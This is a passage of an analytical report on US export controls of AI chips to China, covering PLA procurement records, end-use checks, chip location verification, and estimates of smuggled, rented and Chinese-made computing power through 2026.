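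None of this proves that the PLA has a working system. A unit may get no suitable bid, or buy something and never use it. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure adoption, and McFaul and Bresnick cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses. The collection contains no classified purchases, which may well be the most important ones. The documents are no longer online, and CSET does not cite them individually because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

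Other researchers have found similar requests, although they probably searched some of the same websites. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 purchasing records for the data company WireScreen. In those records, military units and academies made 540 requests for specific models of chips and computing equipment from 2019 to 2025, nearly half of them for A100s or A800s, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, counted dozens of documents in six months that called for DeepSeek. These were a tiny part of military buying, since the purchasing site posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that called for DeepSeek and one that mentioned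 Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all of Jamestown's findings.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons. The PLA's purchasing requests make it hard to believe that it avoids American chips altogether. But many of the documents in CSET's collection require domestic technology, so he may be right about the PLA's long-term goal.

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, draws a fairly moderate conclusion from the same evidence. He says that access to American chips clearly helps the PLA and that Washington should tighten the controls. But he adds that several military uses of AI, especially recognising objects in images, don't necessarily need advanced chips, so stricter controls would not endanger China's military AI plans "across the board". He sees no sign that American companies sell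 directly to the PLA, but thinks third-party distributors probably do.

### Who sells to the army

Contract awards are better evidence than requests because they name a winner. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, looking closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these organisations were companies that reported no state ownership, and the United States had sanctioned very few of those companies. But state-owned defence groups and their associated institutes made up eleven of the top fifteen winners. The awards that gave a price were modest, averaging about $256,000.

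The study relied on companies' own accounts of their ownership, so some of the "private" firms surely have undisclosed state ties. Even so, an exporter who screened only for well-known defence companies would miss most of the PLA's regular AI suppliers.

The university purchases are even harder to classify as military or civilian. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the university bought two H200s from a local supplier in October 2026 for its management school. Its cybersecurity school had already rented servers with eight H200s each. Another of its institutes paid for time on at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations, which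 engineers use to design missiles as well as bridges and cars.

Buyers with military links can also be mistaken for civilian ones. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) identifies at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions procured between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, argues that academic status hid the buyers' links to military and intelligence bodies. Yet it also flags a hospital's medical AI platform because Peking University has "indirect ties" to the defence industry. A military-only rule would cover a large part of Chinese science if an indirect tie were enough to make a hospital a military user. Otherwise, the management school probably also has a decent case for being treated as civilian, apart from its university's place on the Entity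 List.

The country-wide control clearly leaks, since all these purchases happened under it. But the quantities in the records are small, and Costello finds that the controls did cause friction and shortages, so narrowing them could still sacrifice some of that effect. A country-wide rule is also simpler to enforce, because any H100 in China got there illegally unless it arrived before the controls or under a licence. Under a military-only rule, officials would have to prove who had used a chip and for what. A reseller in Xi'an could stock H100s legally, and officials would struggle to show what it knew about the final customer.

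The nearest precedent for a military-only rule is the period before October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China's armed forces but let most civilian buyers there purchase AI chips. CSET examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020, and concluded that the PLA's progress in AI largely depended on continued access to such chips. The sample is small, but it suggests that the military restrictions had not cut off the supply.

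### How Washington stopped relying on the distinction

From the 1990s, the United States generally approved exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to civilian buyers, but refused exports that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. This policy depended on telling civilian buyers from military ones. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) traces how the policy changed and argues that American officials gradually lost confidence that they could make this distinction.

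Kot's central concept is "dual-use distinguishability", how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. Most writers treat this as a matter of engineering, but Kot also considers the political economy of the country that has the technology. A company's civilian status gives foreigners less reassurance if the state can make private companies serve its aims, or if civilian and military industries are so closely connected that an advance in one is likely to reach the other.

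China's military purchases and its end use of chips have both become harder to check. Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods from 1978, mostly to help the economy. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to his defence policy, also brings civilian technology into the armed forces. The US government responded by adding a growing number of Chinese companies to the Entity List, and then by restricting exports of advanced chips to the whole country.

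Kot describes the result as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. China may support its AI companies for commercial reasons, but if the United States cannot rule out a military purpose, it will restrict them anyway, and China will then have more reason to bring them under state direction. This can happen even if neither government wants a conflict. A military-only rule would therefore be more workable if Beijing made the boundary between civilian and military use clearer, but it has had little interest in doing so.

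The thesis is better evidence about American perceptions than about China. Growing fear of China could have produced both the controls and the belief that Chinese civilian companies are inseparable from the army, and Kot leaves testing this to later research. Kot also warns against generalising from one case. Triolo, the consultant who thinks officials exaggerate military-civil fusion, could accept most of Kot's history and still think American officials drew the wrong conclusion.

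### Checking the buyer

In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on paperwork before a sale and occasional visits afterwards. For the H200, BIS (2026) requires paperwork that includes the buyer's procedures for screening its customers. It also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, but the test covers their performance and security, not who will use them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) adds that licensees must identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. A military-only rule would depend on customer screening, but Chinese buyers do much of it and have little reason of their own to turn away their country's army.

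An exporter also can't rely on dealing with reputable firms. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that since 2022, at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids to supply organisations on the Entity List for military ties. Some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips, though the records don't show that every deal included them. These companies may well have thousands of civilian customers too.

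The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes these visits, called end-use checks, as on-site verification of a foreign party to a transaction. An American export control officer goes to the buyer's premises, confirms that the goods are there, and tries to establish that the buyer is using them as promised. In China this requires the cooperation of both the government and the company. In October 2022 BIS announced that it could move firms from its Unverified List to the much stricter Entity List if it could not check them within 60 days. Officials credited this policy with a jump in completed checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). By January 2024 BIS had completed more than 130 checks since the change, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use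 Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Pressure can therefore get inspectors access, at least for a while.

BIS still makes very few checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 checks after shipment in China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, against 9.3 million exports, or about one in 14,600. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the exports presumably include many goods that raise no concern. BIS also mishandled checks it had chosen to make. Auditors found 99 of the 642 still open, some after years. No officer had ever visited in 23 of those cases, and BIS managers learned this from the auditors. BIS had also failed to put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory cases on its watch list. It accepted the auditors' recommendations.

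More staff would help with some of these checks. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy could let China buy just under a million H200s, which would fill about 125,000 servers at eight chips each. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 shipments of all kinds for checks. Large buyers put thousands of servers in one building, so a few visits could cover many of the chips. However, an officer could confirm that every chip was there and still not know what the chips had been used for, or by whom. If the owner rents them out, the user may be in another city.

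### What a chip can reveal about itself

Several proposals would have the chips supply some of the missing information. The most developed is location verification, which works by timing. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that it holds, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

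maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

If a chip replies to a server within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of that server. Congestion or an indirect route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A quick reply to a server in Singapore can therefore prove that a chip is there. If smugglers have taken the chip to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, its reply will take at least 26 milliseconds.

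rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* considers two ways around this. The owner can disconnect the chip, which is easy but would alert BIS. Or the owner can forge the replies, which may mean extracting the key from each chip separately and would be very hard to do for thousands of them. Nvidia has already written software that can indicate which country certain chips are in, although Tang and Tran say it seems to work only on the Blackwell generation.

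Checking a chip's location by measuring signal delay would be valuable for catching smugglers under the present rules, but much less useful for enforcing a military-only rule, because the chips would be allowed in China. The method locates a chip to within tens or hundreds of miles. It might show that a chip sold to a company in Hangzhou had been moved to Xi'an, if the United States had trusted servers close enough to measure the delay. But it could not distinguish a commercial data centre in Xi'an from Northwestern Polytechnical University in the same city. Even an exact address would not identify a customer renting the chip remotely.

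Someone would have to examine the work itself to learn its purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that some kinds of monitoring already work when the operator cooperates. For example, software that looks at power use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but no one has systematically tested it against operators who are trying to disguise their work. It also separates AI training from other computing, while a military-only rule would need to separate military from civilian uses. A navy and a port authority could train the same ship-recognition model on the same satellite pictures, and the power use would be identical.

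Chips could also count their own operations and stop at a limit until the seller renewed a licence. Ansari says this still needs research. One estimate is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. The meter could cap how much computing a buyer does. It could also make chips useless to a buyer working for the army, but only after officials had discovered that work.

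Inspecting the data and code would be more informative, but few customers anywhere would agree to it. Tang and Tran note that stricter customer checks already raise counterintelligence worries abroad and can push buyers towards domestic chips. The Chinese government seems unlikely to let an American company monitor what Chinese data centres compute. rebuilding.tech favours easier exports of chips with built-in safeguards, but only to allied and neutral countries, because a determined state could defeat the safeguards. On that view, hardware safeguards do not justify unrestricted sales to civilians in China.

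### Models that anyone can download

Even perfect checks on chips would not stop the navy in the earlier example from downloading a model that a civilian lab trained on lawfully bought chips, because the download involves no transaction for BIS to license. The purchasing requests suggest that the PLA wants to use models in this way. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises several requests described in a joint report by the Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In May, a military buyer asked for DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models to run on an internal network with no internet connection. A July notice asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Airbnb told the same committees that it runs customised Qwen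 models on servers in the United States for customer support. The developer of an open-weight model has no more control over the PLA's use of it than over Airbnb's.

Some labs may have a closer relationship with the military. The committees report that people associated with a Chinese military cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, and have "moderate confidence" that this indicates a channel between them. They do not say what the visitors discussed. If Zhipu were doing work for the unit, an end-use rule could at least apply to it, but if a lab only publishes its models, there would be no military work to find.

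McFaul and Bresnick infer that slowing China's best labs would also slow the PLA. That seems right, but the size of the effect depends on how much the PLA gains from a newer model. Drafting medical records and translating documents probably don't require one. Controlling drones might, but Jamestown quotes Chinese military researchers who worry about a DeepSeek model's unstable outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Fixing some of these problems may depend more on testing than on a larger training run.

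The PLA could also use American open models, which a Chinese chip shortage does not affect. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to run "DeepSeek-70B", and the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had published that January was a version of Meta's Llama, further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's own model. So at least one of the Chinese models in these records is probably built on an American one. Chip export controls can hold back the PLA by weakening Chinese open models only to the extent that those models would otherwise be better than American ones, or that the PLA is unwilling to use a foreign model. It may be somewhat unwilling, since many of its requests require domestic technology.

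The PLA needs chips to run any model it downloads, and a military-only rule would still deny it American ones, at least on paper. That is a small obstacle for modest uses. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes, so two H100s can hold it and the laboratory's sixteen could run eight copies. Jamestown found that one of the biggest suppliers of DeepSeek systems to the PLA builds mainly on Huawei's processors. The shortage would matter more if the PLA wanted to give every staff officer a reasoning model or have thousands of AI agents search for security holes around the clock. It would then need as many chips as a large commercial service, and an order that size would be considerably harder to disguise as a purchase for a management school.

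## Estimates of how much computing power Chinese labs have

How much computing power a military-only rule would add depends on how much Chinese labs already get from licensed imports, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and chips made by Chinese companies. No government publishes a full count, so independent researchers have estimated the total from company accounts, indictments, customs records and press reports.

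Most estimates measure computing power in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, divides a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. An H200 counts as one H100, a B200 as about 2.5, and an H20 as 0.15. These ratios differ a little from those based on TPP. The B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of an H100 because TPP includes its speed on 4-bit numbers, but its 8-bit speed is roughly the same as the B200's.

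### Licensed imports

Licensed imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their filings show roughly what they sell in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, puts these imports at about 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. H20s account for 224,000 of that, or nearly half. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US restricted the chip in April 2025, and each counts as 0.15 H100 equivalents.

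That figure understates the H20's usefulness, because the chip has unusually fast memory for its computing speed. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, the licensed total would be about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

The H200 has added very little to Chinese labs' computing power so far. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and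 export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland by November.

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken the export rules, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that the Justice Department is investigating.

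After this admission, the argument is mostly about quantity. CNAS (2025) made an early estimate, partly by searching three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for restricted chips, and sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. It also used press reports, and its median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled during 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000.

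ChinaTalk extended this work to 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100 equivalents for that year. The same simulation had earlier given 240,000. The estimate rose 30% because of a single indictment, in which US prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total computing power smuggled in two ways. One starts from alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the total, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100 equivalents.

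The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply, which brought the estimate to 700,000. Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 660,000 up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

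That range is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the uncertainty most when their errors are unrelated, but some of the same cases appear in both. Supermicro's servers (141,000 H100 equivalents) and Megaspeed's missing chips (111,000) also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. The Megaspeed figure rests on an audit in which Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had imported. Grunewald notes that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of them at other warehouses, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100 equivalents. But Grunewald also cites a report that one network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, and it is unclear how much this overlaps with the Megaspeed case.

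### The 1.5 gigawatt figure

The consultancy SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, gives a higher estimate. In November, its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips like the H20 that Nvidia designed for that market. The figure comes from the firm's model of where every AI chip is made and sent. The full model is available only to paying customers.

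Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the number of chips depends on how much power each one needs. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, or one kilowatt each. That seems a little high if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and the rest of the server. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip for everything, it would be about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt. Grunewald says the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI, which assumes that half of the chips in them were B200s, counts them as 141,000 H100 equivalents. At that ratio:

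1,500 ÷ 100 × 141,000 ≈ 2.1 million

So 1.5 gigawatts is somewhere around 1.1 to 2.1 million H100 equivalents, depending on the mix of chips.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in December, presents some of the supporting evidence, which comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The gap looks suspicious because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI servers.

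But Nanos and colleagues acknowledge an innocent explanation for the gap. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The gap shows that servers reach China through other countries, which is often legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers with no AI chips, which can be sent to most Chinese buyers without a licence.

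Price is stronger evidence. Servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. Ordinary servers cost far less, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States. This suggests that AI servers make up a larger share of this trade, but not that there are more of them.

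Other innocent explanations could account for part of it. Some of the expensive servers may hold licensed H200s. Grunewald's 40,000 chips would fill 5,000 eight-chip servers, worth about $2 billion at $400,000 each. Memory has become scarcer and more expensive, which also raises the price of ordinary servers, though hardly to $400,000. The price test would also fail if customs officials had counted whole racks of ordinary servers as single units.

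Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server costs $400,000 and holds eight B200s:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 × 2.5 = 550,000 H100 equivalents

The answer would be 220,000 if the servers held H200s instead. Both figures include any licensed chips in the total.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found a similar pattern in earlier years. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, but this comparison doesn't depend on indictments or on what sellers tell journalists.

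Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 through the end of 2025, plus 550,000 for 2026, comes to about 1.2 million, which is within the range for 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis supplied the trade data for 2026, so this is only a partial check on its model. Still, a total much below 300,000 now seems hard to defend, and one above a million is quite plausible.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting is probably Chinese companies' largest single source of computing power, and also the one researchers know least about. ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented computing power is 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and suspected data centres that serve Chinese companies, then applied a multiplier to account for those it had missed. The biggest uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Malaysia. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that ByteDance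 was deploying about 36,000 B200s in another Malaysian project, through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those chips would be equivalent to 90,000 H100s.

Chinese labs have plenty of computing power available to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available commercially. ChinaTalk's median estimate would be a ninth of that commercial supply.

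Chinese labs can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending signals to another country, but the chips in a rented cluster are all in the same building, so it makes little difference if the engineer giving the instructions is in Beijing. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

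Once the grace period for existing data centres ends in February 2027, the November 2026 rule on remote access could take away much of the computing power that Chinese labs rent. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It is too early to tell how much computing power the labs will lose.

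### Chips made in China

On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which attributes the change to a pause in official Nvidia exports. ChinaTalk counts 904,000 H100 equivalents of Chinese-made chips, about 700,000 of them from Huawei and the rest from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller companies.

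Estimates of Huawei's current output vary widely. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites CNAS's average of several forecasts, which is 390,000. Estimates for 2025 differ even more. American officials thought Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced chips that year, according to the House committee, while Epoch AI thinks it made 800,000.

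Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. Huawei's Ascend chips need processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and memory. Huawei entered 2025 with a large stock of dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so it could assemble far more chips than it could have with Chinese-made parts alone.

China can now print a lot of dies. It cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, but it can make fairly advanced chips on older "immersion" machines by exposing the most detailed layers several times. The American Enterprise Institute gives one of the higher estimates of what this allows. It reckons that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, each capable of up to 2.4 million passes over a silicon wafer in a year. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, some of them repeated, so with roughly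 100 passes per wafer:

90 × 2.4 million ÷ 100 ≈ 2.2 million wafers

The institute's estimate of "several million" seems slightly high, even if every machine ran perfectly. But Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, which would take well under 100,000 wafers even at poor yields. The institute concludes that China can almost certainly meet this target with the machines it has. It wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China such machines and servicing the ones already there.

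The latest Ascend chips, however, have two processor dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips. At about half the computing power of an H100 each, these would equal only about 400,000 H100s, close to the CNAS average. The American Enterprise Institute itself puts China's current output at 1% to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is a problem for SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new dies. The American Enterprise Institute cites yields as low as 20% for its 5-nanometre process. Defects are scattered over the wafer, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same density of defects, a die with an area of *A* square millimetres would have a yield of:

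0.7^(*A* ÷ 137)

This gives yields of about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 chip and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the new one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies to raise the yield. The smaller dies limit the new chip to about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which is four years older.

The tighter limit at present is high-bandwidth memory, which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues identified as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025). Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, 750,000 will use slower memory, 430,000 will use high-bandwidth memory that was stockpiled by Huawei or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 will use high-bandwidth memory smuggled in during 2026. Only 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will be gone by the end of 2026,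 and the 430,000 chips that depend on it account for more than a third of Huawei's computing output.

People disagree about how fast China can replace the foreign memory. The House committee says that CXMT, the main Chinese producer, has not reached mass production. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* says CXMT already ships the type that South Korea's SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Epoch AI takes a position between these, using a forecast that CXMT will raise its production of this memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100 equivalents a year with Chinese memory, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

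More processor dies would not help much until the memory shortage eases. Geopolitechs cites a Financial Times report that Huawei has three chip factories under construction and that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. If memory stays short, many of the added dies will go unused until more memory is available, or go into chips with slower memory.

H100 equivalents also overstate how useful Huawei's chips are in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train a model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

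### Chinese and American totals

ChinaTalk's four categories add up to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague, Nick Corvino, separately estimated the total based on what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and got almost the same number. The close match was probably partly luck, given how wide the ranges are. A reader pointed out an official Chinese speech that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

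| Source | Chinese stock, early 2026 (H100 equivalents) | Added during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | About 40,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) to 660,000 (Epoch AI) | 220,000 to 550,000, from trade data |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 390,000 to 880,000, Huawei only |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | Unknown |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, that would put about 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China. Counting rented chips as Chinese lowers the US-to-China ratio from about 7:1 to 5:1.

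American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives a more lopsided estimate, with American firms holding 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. But it classifies chips by the company that designed them, so an Nvidia H20 in Shanghai counts as American.

Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but China may well have bigger sites that outsiders haven't found. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters, warns that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds.

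The national totals also include chips that banks, government agencies and video apps use for purposes other than training or running language models. The labs that publish models therefore have only part of the 2.8 million, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much. Some labs' arrangements for computing power are unclear even to investors. According to financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

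### What unrestricted civilian sales could add

If the United States let any civilian buyer in China order Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing allowed the imports, how many could arrive in a year?

World chip supply limits how much computing power Chinese labs can buy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026. China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and the same share of its 2026 output would be about 3 million. Those chips would mostly come out of other customers' orders, since the House committee reports shortages of both memory and TSMC packaging capacity. Supply should grow quickly, however, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

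Chinese budgets are likely to be the tighter limit. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s between the chip's release in 2024 and the restriction in April 2025. At $400,000 for a server with eight B300s, or $50,000 per chip, the same money would buy 360,000 B300s, which have the computing power of about 900,000 H100s.

Chinese buyers might spend more for better chips. If they ordered the same number of B300s in place of the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, they would get 2.2 million H100 equivalents for about $44 billion. That is a lot for China's AI industry. Epoch AI finds that the country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although companies like Alibaba and Tencent can also draw on profits from their other businesses.

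Electricity should not be much of an obstacle. Each B300 needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, so 879,000 of them would need 1.8 gigawatts, and China adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity each year. Finding enough finished data centres might take longer.

So gross sales might be 0.9 to 2.2 million H100 equivalents a year. Some of these would replace smuggled chips, which can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price and would have few buyers if the same chips were legal. Subtracting 550,000, the higher estimate of this year's smuggling, leaves about 0.4 to 1.7 million. Huawei would probably still sell nearly everything it made, because memory limits its output more than demand does.

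Adding this year's supply to ChinaTalk's total gives a Chinese stock of roughly 4 million, if rented capacity stayed level. Unrestricted sales might therefore raise that stock by 10% to 40% in the first year, on top of whatever Huawei added. If Beijing kept holding up imports, as it has with the H200, the increase could be close to zero.

The difference between the two sets of rules would be greater if the November rule works. Under the present policy, Chinese companies might then lose most of the million or so H100 equivalents they rent abroad, while a military-only rule would presumably let them keep renting. Counting these rentals, they could have 1.4 to 2.7 million more H100 equivalents after a year under a military-only rule than under the present policy.

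The big internet companies would probably buy most of the new chips. Alibaba would use some of its chips for the models it publishes. Smaller labs such as Moonshot have less money and would gain mainly if the big companies rented chips to them or if the extra supply lowered rental prices.

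## What followed when the rules were loosened and tightened, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States tightened its rules on chip sales to China twice and loosened them twice. The two loosenings let civilian Chinese companies buy chips that had been off limits shortly before. None of the four changes created a military-only rule, but the loosenings are the closest there has been to a trial of narrower controls.

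The American rules changed amid trade disputes, while demand for AI computing was growing fast and Huawei was making more chips, so the effects of the changes are hard to isolate. The Chinese government also restricted purchases, and its restrictions had more effect on chips entering the country than the American ones did.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and sales stopped almost at once. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the previous quarter.

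The ban did not obviously harm Chinese open models. In July 2025 Moonshot published Kimi K2 and Zhipu published GLM-4.5, which were among the strongest open-weight models of the time. But these releases are poor evidence that chips don't matter, because the labs trained the models on hardware they already had. The ban also lasted only about three months, so the effects of any shortage would have come later.

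The US government reversed its policy in July and began issuing licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare earths. In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for giving the government 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia said later that month that the government had not yet published a regulation to this effect, according to another article in Fortune (2025).

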